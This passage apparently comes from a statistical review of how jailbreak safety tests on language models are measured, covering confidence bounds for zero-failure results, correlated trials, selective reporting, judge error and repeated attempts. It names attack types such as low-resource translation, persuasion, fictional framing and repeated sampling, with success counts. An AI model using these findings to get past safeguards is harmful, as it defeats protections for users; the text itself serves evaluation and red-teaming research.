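Kaur counts each request as a trial, so she considers 520 clean results stronger evidence than 100. Someone who measures attack effort may see 520 plain requests as one weak attack repeated 520 times. Part of this disagreement is statistical and depends on how similar the requests are and how rare failures must be to be acceptable.

Kaur accepts the judge's verdicts and calculates with the resulting failure rate, while Chouldechova and colleagues want to know the judge's error rates for a particular system before they will compare that system with another.

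A developer may also have trained its model on the test. All three approaches allow for this, but applying Kaur's arithmetic to a clean result won't reveal it, and neither will comparing versions. A skilled attacker who can try attacks outside the published list has a better chance of finding out.

They also disagree about which attacks a test should include. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to state the conditions of the attack, and would accept a narrow claim about plain requests if the tester compared it only with equally narrow claims. Testers who measure effort consider such a claim irrelevant if real attackers adapt.

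Who runs the test matters least in Kaur's formula for a fixed suite, which gives the same result whoever runs it, although she favours independent evaluation because of the conflict of interest. It matters most when measuring the effort needed to break a product, because a vendor that hires weak attackers will measure a high level of effort, even if it reports the result accurately.

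## What zero or a few failures can prove

A confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the observed numbers of failures and trials reasonably well. Unlike Kaur's likelihood ratios, it doesn't require anyone to choose an unacceptable failure rate. A failure here is a trial in which the judge classifies the attack as successful. The simplest calculations assume that trials are independent, that each has the same chance p of failure, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

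### The textbook interval at zero

Let k be the number of failures in n trials, so that the observed rate is p̂ = k/n. Most textbooks give this 95% interval for the true rate:

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The standard 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent trials approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If there are no failures, p̂ is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the test used five prompts or 5,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval has zero width whenever a model gets every question right or every question wrong. A single failure in 100 trials gives an interval from −0.95% to 2.95%, even though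 a failure rate can't be negative.

The bootstrap doesn't assume a bell curve. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the observed results and takes the interval from the spread of their averages. But if all 100 observed results are zeros, every new sample is all zeros too, so the interval again runs from 0% to 0%.

Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 100 questions, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also had less than 95% coverage.

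The textbook interval can do far worse near zero, where vendors' results lie. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage drops from 94.5% with 591 trials to 79.2% with 592, because the interval for a single failure just reaches 0.5% at 591 trials and just misses it at 592. About 15% of such tests produce exactly one failure, which accounts for the size of the drop.

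### The exact bound and the rule of three

A better bound comes directly from the probability of a clean result in n independent trials, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls as p rises. The upper bound p<sub>U</sub> is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

A system with any higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time.

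Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p<sub>U</sub>) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

$$p_U\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). The rule slightly overstates the exact bound in small samples. Browne proposes 3/(n + 1.7) as a closer approximation that is still easy to remember (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*).

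| Trials, all without failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Exact bound as a frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 1 in 17 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1 in 34 |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 0.96% | 1 in 105 |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 0.58% | 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 1 in 701 |

The last row uses the size of the largest suite in Kaur's review, a multiple-choice test in Chinese. None of the suites that vendors usually cite for jailbreaks is close to that size.

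A vendor that records no failures on 100 prompts can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its system's failure rate is at most 3%. The 95% means that if testers used this method on many systems, the bound would be too low for at most 5% of them. It isn't the probability that this system's rate is below 3%, since calculating that would require a prior. The bound depends only on the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate one for Grok 4 Fast, whose model card omits that number.

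Bounds for single categories are much weaker. If a suite of 100 requests covers ten kinds of harm with ten requests each, a run with no failures puts an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate in any one category. Bowyer and colleagues advise testers to analyse categories separately, because their requests are not draws from the same source. A vendor therefore can't use the size of the whole suite to support a claim about weapons requests, for example.

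### One or two failures

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the exact bound to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the rate at which a system would have only a 5% chance of producing k failures or fewer:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.05$$

If k is zero, the sum has one term and the equation becomes the one above.

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but repairs the textbook formula. The textbook formula estimates the spread of results from the observed rate, which is why it collapses at zero. Wilson's method instead asks, for each candidate rate p, whether p̂ lies within z standard errors of p, and calculates the standard error from p itself. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

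$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. With no failures, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), so the interval keeps a sensible width.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the failure rate, usually a Beta distribution because it keeps the calculation simple. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). After k failures in n trials, it becomes Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval's limits are percentiles of that distribution.

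These are the results for 100 trials, in per cent.

| 95% interval or bound | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, two-sided | 0 to 0 | −0.95 to 2.95 | −0.74 to 4.74 |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 0 to 3.62 | 0.03 to 5.45 | 0.24 to 7.04 |
| Wilson, two-sided | 0 to 3.70 | 0.18 to 5.45 | 0.55 to 7.00 |
| Beta with uniform prior, two-sided | 0.03 to 3.59 | 0.24 to 5.39 | 0.62 to 6.97 |
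| Clopper–Pearson, upper bound only | 2.95 | 4.66 | 6.16 |
| Wilson, upper bound only | 2.63 | 4.36 | 5.86 |
| Beta with uniform prior, upper bound only | 2.92 | 4.61 | 6.10 |

All the methods except the textbook interval give nearly the same upper limit. The number of failures matters more than which of these methods is used. For example, a vendor whose system fails twice in 100 trials can't rule out a true failure rate of 6%.

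The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval also makes a larger difference than the choice of method. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which gives a lower figure from the same data. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, for which the upper limit after zero failures in n trials is 1 − (α/2)<sup>1/n</sup>, where α is the total allowed error. At 95% confidence and 100 trials, this gives 3.62% instead of 2.95%. Since the lower limit is zero anyway, 3.62% is in effect a one-sided 97.5% bound. A one-sided bound is enough to claim that a failure rate is "at most" some value, but giving a range where the rate probably lies requires both ends. Either is valid, but a reader who compares two vendors has to use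 the same one for both.

When a test finds no failures and the claim is about the maximum failure rate, the exact one-sided bound is the best choice because it takes one line to calculate and its stated confidence level holds. Wilson's one-sided 95% bound for 100 trials without a failure is 2.63%. That is too low, since a system with a true rate just above it would still pass all 100 trials about 7% of the time, more than the 5% a 95% bound allows. Wilson's good reputation comes from two-sided intervals, and it doesn't carry over because, as Brown and colleagues caution, one-sided intervals have different errors.

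For a two-sided range when there are only a few failures, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval. They consider Clopper–Pearson too wide because its coverage is usually above 95%. That objection is fair when researchers want a typical margin of error, but a regulator may prefer Clopper–Pearson because its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate. For samples above 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures and then applies the textbook formula. It works less well at the extremes. For no failures in 100, it runs from −0.7% to 4.6%.

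### How much the prior contributes

A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives almost the same answer as the exact bound, but other priors may not. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice that assumes little. After 100 trials with no failures, it gives an upper bound of 1.9%, compared with 2.9% for the uniform prior.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for medical imaging that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. A doctor might instead expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, which harmed 0.15% of patients, and be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. With this prior, the bound after the same 167 patients is 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues prefer the second analysis because a uniform prior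 gives half its weight to the absurd idea that the agent harms most patients.

An AI developer could reason the same way from its previous model's measured failure rate. This might be sensible if the two models are similar, but the bound would be about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure, and most of the difference would come from the prior. A customer who sees only the final bound can't tell how much of it the new test supports. A vendor that uses an informative prior should therefore also publish the prior and the raw count.

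Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating an upper bound as a best estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first child to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using Bayes' rule, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder when they took the rule-of-three upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, and a 5.3% chance when they took the mean of their updated distribution for that rate. The upper bound guarded against overrating the test, but it made the disorder look less likely. In the same way, a vendor could explain away real failures by using a generous upper bound on its judge's false-alarm rate.

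### How often a bad system passes

A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> chance of producing a clean result, meaning no failures in n trials. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability because it is the chance that a regulator who certifies every system with a clean result would certify this one. The last column of the table gives the number of trials needed to bring this probability below 5%.

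| True failure rate | 100 trials | 313 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 4.3% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 21% | 7.4% | Under 0.01% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 12% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 81% | 29,956 |

A system that fails once in a thousand requests has a 59% chance of getting through all of AdvBench without a failure, so a vendor learns little from a clean run about whether such rare failures occur. If the system failed 1% of the time, a clean run would be very unlikely. Kaur finds that seven of the eight suites in her review have the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at a 1% rate, and that none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%.

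The required numbers come from solving the formula for n:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The exact bound can also be solved for n instead of p. A test with no failures needs at least 299 prompts to put the upper bound below 1%.

Requiring zero failures in 299 prompts keeps the chance of certifying a system with a true failure rate of 1% below 5%. But a system with half that rate has only a 22% chance of passing, so the test would reject most systems that are twice as good as the standard requires. Allowing a few failures in a larger sample would separate the two kinds of system better, and the regulator would need the Clopper–Pearson calculation to do this.

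### Repeated and related trials

Testers often run each request several times, because many systems sample their answers. Suppose a tester runs 72 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures. Those 720 runs may carry much less information than 720 separate scenarios would, because a system that handles a scenario safely once will probably do so again.

The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The result is the effective sample size:

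$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between runs | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (runs fully independent) | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (repeats add nothing) | 72 | 4.1% |

The same clean result supports a bound of 0.42% or one almost ten times higher, depending on a correlation that vendors rarely report.

The middle rows are approximations, because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each scenario has its own failure rate and these rates follow a Beta distribution with average μ. At a correlation of 0.5, the probability that one scenario gets through ten runs cleanly is

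$$\prod_{j=1}^{10}\left(1-\frac{\mu}{j}\right)$$

Raising this to the power of 72 and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 1.4%, compared with 2.3% from the shortcut. Under this model, ten runs of a scenario count as about 2.9 independent runs for detecting a rare failure, compared with 1.8 using the design effect. The shortcut is conservative here, though a differently shaped distribution of failure rates would give a different answer.

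A tester can't estimate the correlation from data with no failures, because doing so requires seeing whether failures cluster in the same scenarios. The tester could borrow an estimate from a similar system that sometimes failed. Otherwise, the honest course is to report results for both extremes of correlation.

Each bound is correct for a different question. The 0.42% bound applies to the average failure rate on these 72 scenarios, provided each run starts afresh. It holds even if some scenarios are riskier than others, because unequal rates make zero failures less likely than equal rates with the same average. The 4.1% bound treats each scenario as one trial and applies to new scenarios of the same kind. It is an upper limit on the share in which the system would fail at least once in ten runs, which is the per-goal rate for an attacker with ten attempts. This bound needs no assumption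 about the correlation between repeats.

Even the 4.1% bound holds only if the scenarios are independent. If the tester wrote them from eight templates, and the system treats all scenarios from one template alike, the test has only eight independent trials and the bound rises to 31%.

How much you learn from repeating a request depends on the system's settings. Under HarmBench's greedy decoding, running a request ten times would reveal no more than running it once. In products that sample their answers, developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt and saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A bound on the rate of harmful responses calculated from the first experiment would have been correct at 0.7 but could not have been relied on at 1.0.

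It is easy to lose track of whether a failure rate counts prompts or responses, as Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows. According to Kaur, the card reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. The exact two-sided interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been between four and 20. The rate per response, which is closer to what a user encounters, could then be between 0.24% and 1.2%, before allowing for chance.

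### Why cluster methods also collapse

Statisticians have a standard tool for related trials, the clustered standard error. It adds a term to the ordinary standard error for every pair of results from the same cluster. Let y<sub>i,t</sub> be 1 if trial i in cluster t failed and 0 if not, and let ȳ be the overall failure rate:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clust}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(y_{i,t}-\bar y)(y_{j,t}-\bar y)}$$

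If two trials in a cluster tend to fail together, the product of their deviations from the mean ȳ is positive on average, and the correction for clustering widens the interval. With no failures, every y is zero and so is ȳ, which makes every product zero. The ordinary standard error is also zero, so a vendor could apply the correction properly and still publish an interval with no width.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that clustered standard errors gave poor coverage in small samples, even when there were failures. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. It treats the correlation as unknown and gives it a prior. This avoids the collapse at zero failures, but a result with no failures provides little information about the correlation, so the prior strongly influences the answer.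 Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that puts half its weight on correlations above 0.59, which is cautious for repeated runs of one scenario and probably too cautious for loosely related requests.

If vendors published the counts, readers could make at least rough corrections. Kaur proposes a reporting template with the exact number of failures, the number of trials in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt, and an estimate of the correlation or an upper limit on it. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, she found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. No document described how the trials depended on one another.

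### Comparing two small counts

Suppose that one vendor reports no failures in 100 trials and a competitor reports three. The first product looks better, and a sales page could truthfully say 0% against 3%. Fisher's exact test asks how easily chance could produce this difference. If both systems were equally vulnerable and there were three failures in 200 trials, the probability that all three belonged to the second system would be

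$$\frac{100}{200}\times\frac{99}{199}\times\frac{98}{198}\approx0.12$$

If one system has zero failures in 100 attempts and a competitor has three, the two-sided p-value is about 0.25, because two equally robust systems with three failures between them would have all three fall on the same system about a quarter of the time. That is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the results don't show a difference between the systems. The competitor would need six failures in 100 to cross the threshold. Doubling both samples would also be enough if the rates stayed the same, since zero in 200 against six in 200 gives a p-value of 0.03.

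Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative for small samples and prefer to calculate the probability that one system has the higher failure rate. With uniform priors, that probability is about 94% for the competitor. A buyer choosing between the two products who knows nothing else about them could reasonably prefer the first. The result is still too weak to support a public claim of superiority. Both calculations also assume the same judge, attacks and settings, which vendors rarely share.

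If both systems faced the same 100 prompts, a paired test, which uses only the prompts on which the systems differed, is more appropriate. A reader usually can't count those prompts from the totals, but here the first system never failed, so there must be three, all favouring it. The probability of all three favouring the same system by chance is 2 × 0.5<sup>3</sup>, which is again 0.25.

A reader who knows the rule of three might make a different mistake and compare the first system's upper bound of 3% with the competitor's observed rate of 3%. The systems then look identical, even though the first number is a worst case and the second is an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives this mixing of methods as an argument against using the rule of three to compare medical interventions. The paper also notes that combining several bounds makes the result more pessimistic.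 For example, a system with no failures in two categories of 100 requests has a bound of 3% in each. Averaging those bounds gives 3%, but the bound for its average rate over both categories is only 1.5%, because it's unlikely that both results were lucky.

### Reporting the best of several tests

All of these bounds assume that the vendor would have published the result whatever it was. Suppose that a system has a true failure rate of 0.5%, and that the vendor runs five independent suites of 100 prompts. The probability of a clean result on any one suite is 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61%. The probability of at least one clean result among the five is

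$$1-(1-0.995^{100})^5\approx0.99$$

The vendor can almost certainly publish a result with no failures, even though it should expect two or three failures across all 500 prompts.

| True failure rate | Clean on one suite chosen in advance | Clean on at least one of five | Clean on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 99% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 13% | 51% | Under 0.01% |
| 3% | 5% | 22% | Under 0.01% |

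If the vendor runs five suites and publishes only the best result, a system with a true rate just above 3% has about a 22% chance of producing a misleading 3% bound, rather than 5%. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many suites were run. With five suites, they would divide the allowed error by five, which raises the bound to 4.5%.

Real suites overlap, so their results are not independent. For the system with a 0.5% rate, the chance of at least one clean result would be between 61% and 99%. But vendors can also choose among judges, model versions, safety settings and numbers of attempts, and someone who stops testing after the first good result may not think of that as selection.

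A good vendor would often do better to publish all its results. Three failures in 500 independent trials give an upper bound of about 1.5%, half the bound from a single suite of 100 trials with no failures. The reported rate would rise from 0% to 0.6%, but the vendor could support a stronger claim. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before testing, as drug companies do with trials. Readers could then see which planned tests are missing from a report.

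### What no interval covers

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation by assuming that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. Jailbreak suites aren't random samples, because their authors write requests that seem harmful to them, in forms that occur to them, usually in English. The 3% bound for 100 trials without a failure therefore applies, at best, to other requests that the same authors might have written in the same way.

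In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) show how large the remaining error can be. They gave open models the 200 standard HarmBench requests in English, then translated versions in about 60 languages. They also tested a set with local references and added jailbreak wording. Three of the models had no failures on the English originals, so all three had the same exact upper bound of 1.5% on their failure rate.

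| Model | English originals | Translated, average | Local references and jailbreak wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 16.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B's English result predicted its other results well. Olmo's failure rate after translation was about nine times the upper bound from its English result, and the Apertus model did worst once the requests included jailbreak wording. The three clean results were identical, so a buyer could not have used them to tell the models apart. A larger English suite would have narrowed the bound without fixing this, because the error came from the kind of request rather than the number of requests.

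The assumption of random sampling is least plausible for a deliberate attacker, who reuses whatever works. If a system fails on one phrasing in a thousand, a test of randomly chosen phrasings will measure a 0.1% failure rate, but an attacker who has found the right phrasing may succeed nearly every time.

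## How the judge and the number of attempts change the rate

The upper bounds for a clean result assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge misses successful attacks, a vendor can honestly report no failures for a system that failed several times. Most bounds also describe one attempt per request, but an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight types of attack against three small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a subset without near-duplicates, so each attack had 150 pairings of request and model. They then applied three judging procedures:

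- keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list
- a classifier, which another team had trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers
- a language-model judge, Qwen3 30B, which followed the written scoring instructions from StrongREJECT.

The table gives the number of successes out of 150.

| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language-model judge |
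|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| Repeated rephrasing by another model | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Repeated rewriting by the target model | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| Fictional scenarios | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Gradient-based search | 99 | 32 | 40 |
| Genetic search | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| Persuasion | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| Examples of compliance placed before the request | 21 | 2 | 23 |
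| No attack | 19 | 2 | 12 |

Some attacks drew one response per request and others up to 25, so the table doesn't rank them fairly. But it shows how much a rate can depend on the judge, since translation ranked first under keyword matching and the classifier but last under the language-model judge.

Keyword matching and the language-model judge gave opposite verdicts in at least 140 of the 150 translation cases. Under any single definition of success, one of them was wrong each time. The study had no human reference labels, so the counts can't show which one. The two methods may also have been measuring different things, since a response can avoid refusing without giving any help.

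A partial manual review suggests that many of the translation "successes" did not answer the request. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected for the classifier, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. At most 19 of the 50 answered the request, but the classifier counted 40 as successes. If a success requires an answer, the classifier was wrong at least 21 times.

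The result for fictional scenarios is harder to interpret. This attack drew one response per request, so the gap between 0 and 56 can't come from the judges picking different responses. The classifier may have missed harmful content inside stories, or the language model, which is instructed to give the higher score when in doubt, may have given high scores to vivid stories with little usable information. A vendor that used the classifier could report no successful attacks in 150 trials, with an exact 95% upper bound of 2.0%, while a vendor that used the language model would report a 37% success rate for the same attack on the same models.

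Keyword matching can also be stricter than a language model judge. On Vicuna, it counted 46 of the 50 persuasion attacks as successes, while the language model counted all 50. Responses that apologise and then comply would produce this difference. The persuasion figures need some caution because the language model judge, Qwen3 30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts.

### What StrongREJECT scores

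The scoring instructions come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model first decides whether the response refuses the request. It then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is, and the method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

StrongREJECT gives a score of zero to refusals and to responses that comply but get the lowest rating on both scales. It has no threshold for success, so an average StrongREJECT score isn't an ASR. An average of 0.2 could mean that one response in five was fully harmful, or that every response was slightly harmful. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, which means that the two original ratings had to add up to at least seven out of ten.

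The StrongREJECT team designed the score this way because earlier judges mostly checked whether the model had refused. One earlier paper claimed a 43% success rate for a translation attack against GPT-4. When the team tried to reproduce it, the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent, much like the Vicuna responses that only repeated the request.

To test this more widely, the team had five paid labellers rate four models' responses to 60 of its requests under 17 attacks. It compared the median rating for each of 1,361 responses with scores from automated judges. All scores run from 0 to 1, and a positive bias means the judge overstated the harm.

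| Judge | Average bias | Average error on responses that people rated at least partly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.212 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.012 | 0.196 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.761 |

The moderation filter correctly gave harmless responses very low scores, but it also gave low scores to many harmful ones, which is the opposite mistake from keyword matching. A vendor that used the filter would therefore overstate its product's safety, and an attack researcher who used keyword matching would overstate how well the attack works.

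The team also found that many attacks make the model less capable, which is one reason non-refusal is a poor sign of success. They applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered the requests anyway. The attacks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions. An attack that prevents a refusal but produces a confused answer is of little use to an attacker who needs working code.

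Even with a strict judge, the rate depended on how many attacks the tester tried. The best single attack averaged a score of 0.74 against GPT-4o, but choosing the best of the 37 attacks for each request raised the average to 0.95.

### Judges checked against people

More recent studies show that judges still miss some successful jailbreaks and wrongly flag other responses. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge for FAR.AI's leaderboard with human labels on 600 responses. The judge uses GPT-5.4 mini to score each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and a jailbreak counts as successful only if all three scores pass a threshold. The judge missed 23.6% of the responses that people considered successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. It missed 33% of the successes in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so comparing raw rates would make the biology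 safeguards look better than they were.

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, reports the reverse pattern on 500 responses. Its judge missed three of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe (1.6%) and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones (13.7%), often because of their topic. The two judges agreed with people almost equally often, 89.0% in the FAR.AI check and 90.8% in this one, so overall agreement doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss unsafe responses or flag safe ones.

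Neither set of error rates applies directly to an ordinary test. For the two models that FAR.AI had found easier to break, Timm and colleagues chose equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged and not flagged. Missed jailbreaks are all among the unflagged responses, so if the judge flags fewer than half of the responses in ordinary use, this sampling makes its miss rate look too low. The SARSteer sample was also stratified.

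A judge that did well in one check may also do badly when a different model runs it. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) gave the StrongREJECT instructions to three small models (8 to 12 billion parameters) and compared their scores with StrongREJECT's human labels. The average error was 0.338, compared with the 0.077 that the StrongREJECT team had measured with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The small models often scored plain refusals well above zero.

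Davis and colleagues also ran five attacks and varied the judge model. With a simple yes-or-no question as the judging prompt, the reported ASR of one gradient-based attack was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B, 10% with Ministral 3 8B and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. Part of this difference comes from the attack itself, because the judge also guided the attack and the team ran it afresh for each judge. But a reader of a paper or a model card would see only the final rate.

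Davis and colleagues propose a different method, in which a language model sees only the response and reconstructs the request that it answers. The model then compares this reconstruction and several decoys with the original request. This reduced the range of success rates for the same attack from 82 percentage points to 12, and the method almost never mistook a refusal for a success. However, it missed many real successes, especially when the response was incomplete. Davis and colleagues accept this because they want to stop attack papers from overstating their results, and they warn against using the method alone to certify a model as safe. A vendor needs to avoid understating the success of attacks, so it should prefer a judge that flags too many responses and have people check them.

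Publishing results from two judges shows how much the choice of judge matters. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several messages, compared two judges with human labels. The GPT-based judge rarely flagged harmless answers but agreed poorly with people on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared the HarmBench classifier with a small StrongREJECT classifier on 5.27 million responses. Their rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The gap varied considerably even among four models built from the same base model. This comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which classifier was more accurate.

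Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. They concede that automated judges, though imperfect, are the only practical way to assess large numbers of responses.

### Correcting a rate for judge error

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Write Se for the judge's sensitivity, which is its true-positive rate, and Sp for its specificity, which is one minus its false-positive rate. Rearranging the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use for the expected ASR gives the true rate α:

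$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

The table applies the correction with the error rates from the two human checks, as an illustration only.

| Reported ASR | Corrected with FAR.AI's error rates | Corrected with SARSteer's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Below zero | Below zero |
| 15% | 17% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 64% | 43% |

A reported attack success rate of 15% could mean a true rate of 17% or 1.5%, depending on the judge. If correcting for the judge's errors gives a negative rate, the judge flagged fewer responses than its false-positive rate alone would predict. The true rate may be close to zero, or the judge may produce fewer false positives on this system than it did when it was checked.

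For a clean result, the correction applies to the upper bound. A vendor with no flagged responses in 520 trials can put a bound of 0.57% on the rate at which the judge flags responses. If the judge misses 30% of successful attacks and never raises a false alarm, it flags only 70% of the real failures, so the bound on the real failure rate is

$$\frac{0.57\%}{1-0.30}\approx0.82\%$$

Assuming that the judge raises no false alarms is cautious, because allowing for them would lower the bound. It is also realistic, because a judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless responses would flag about 12 in 520. A count of zero suggests that its false-positive rate on this system's responses is much lower.

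A judge that misses half of all successes would raise the bound to 1.15%, and one that misses 90% would raise it to 5.7%. Moderate errors therefore weaken a clean result less than a small sample does. But the vendor also has to estimate the judge's sensitivity, often from few examples. If the judge caught 14 of 20 known successes, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 46% to 88%. Using the lower end gives a bound of about 1.3%, with a combined confidence of at least 92.5%.

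The correction fails when the judge consistently misses the kind of harmful response that the system gives. If the language-model judge was right about the fictional scenarios in Nguyen and colleagues' study, the classifier caught none of the 56 successes, so its sensitivity for that attack was zero. Finding no successes with that classifier would then put no bound on the failure rate. A sensitivity of 70%, measured on other kinds of attack, would not reveal the problem. The vendor needs to check the judge on successful attacks of the same kind, which is difficult if its own system has never produced one. The vendor could use responses from a less protected model instead, though they may differ in style.

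### Asking more than once

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. As with a clean result, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is

$$P(\text{success within }K\text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. A vendor that makes one attempt per request would report a 1% success rate, while an attacker who makes 90 attempts per request against the same system would succeed on about 60% of requests.

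Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by sending Llama 2 7B the same 50 AdvBench requests 100 times each, unchanged and with no attack. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. In their main test, with one response per request, these requests had produced no successes on this model under any of the three judges. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests with at least one success was as follows:

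| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language-model judge | 0% | 50% |
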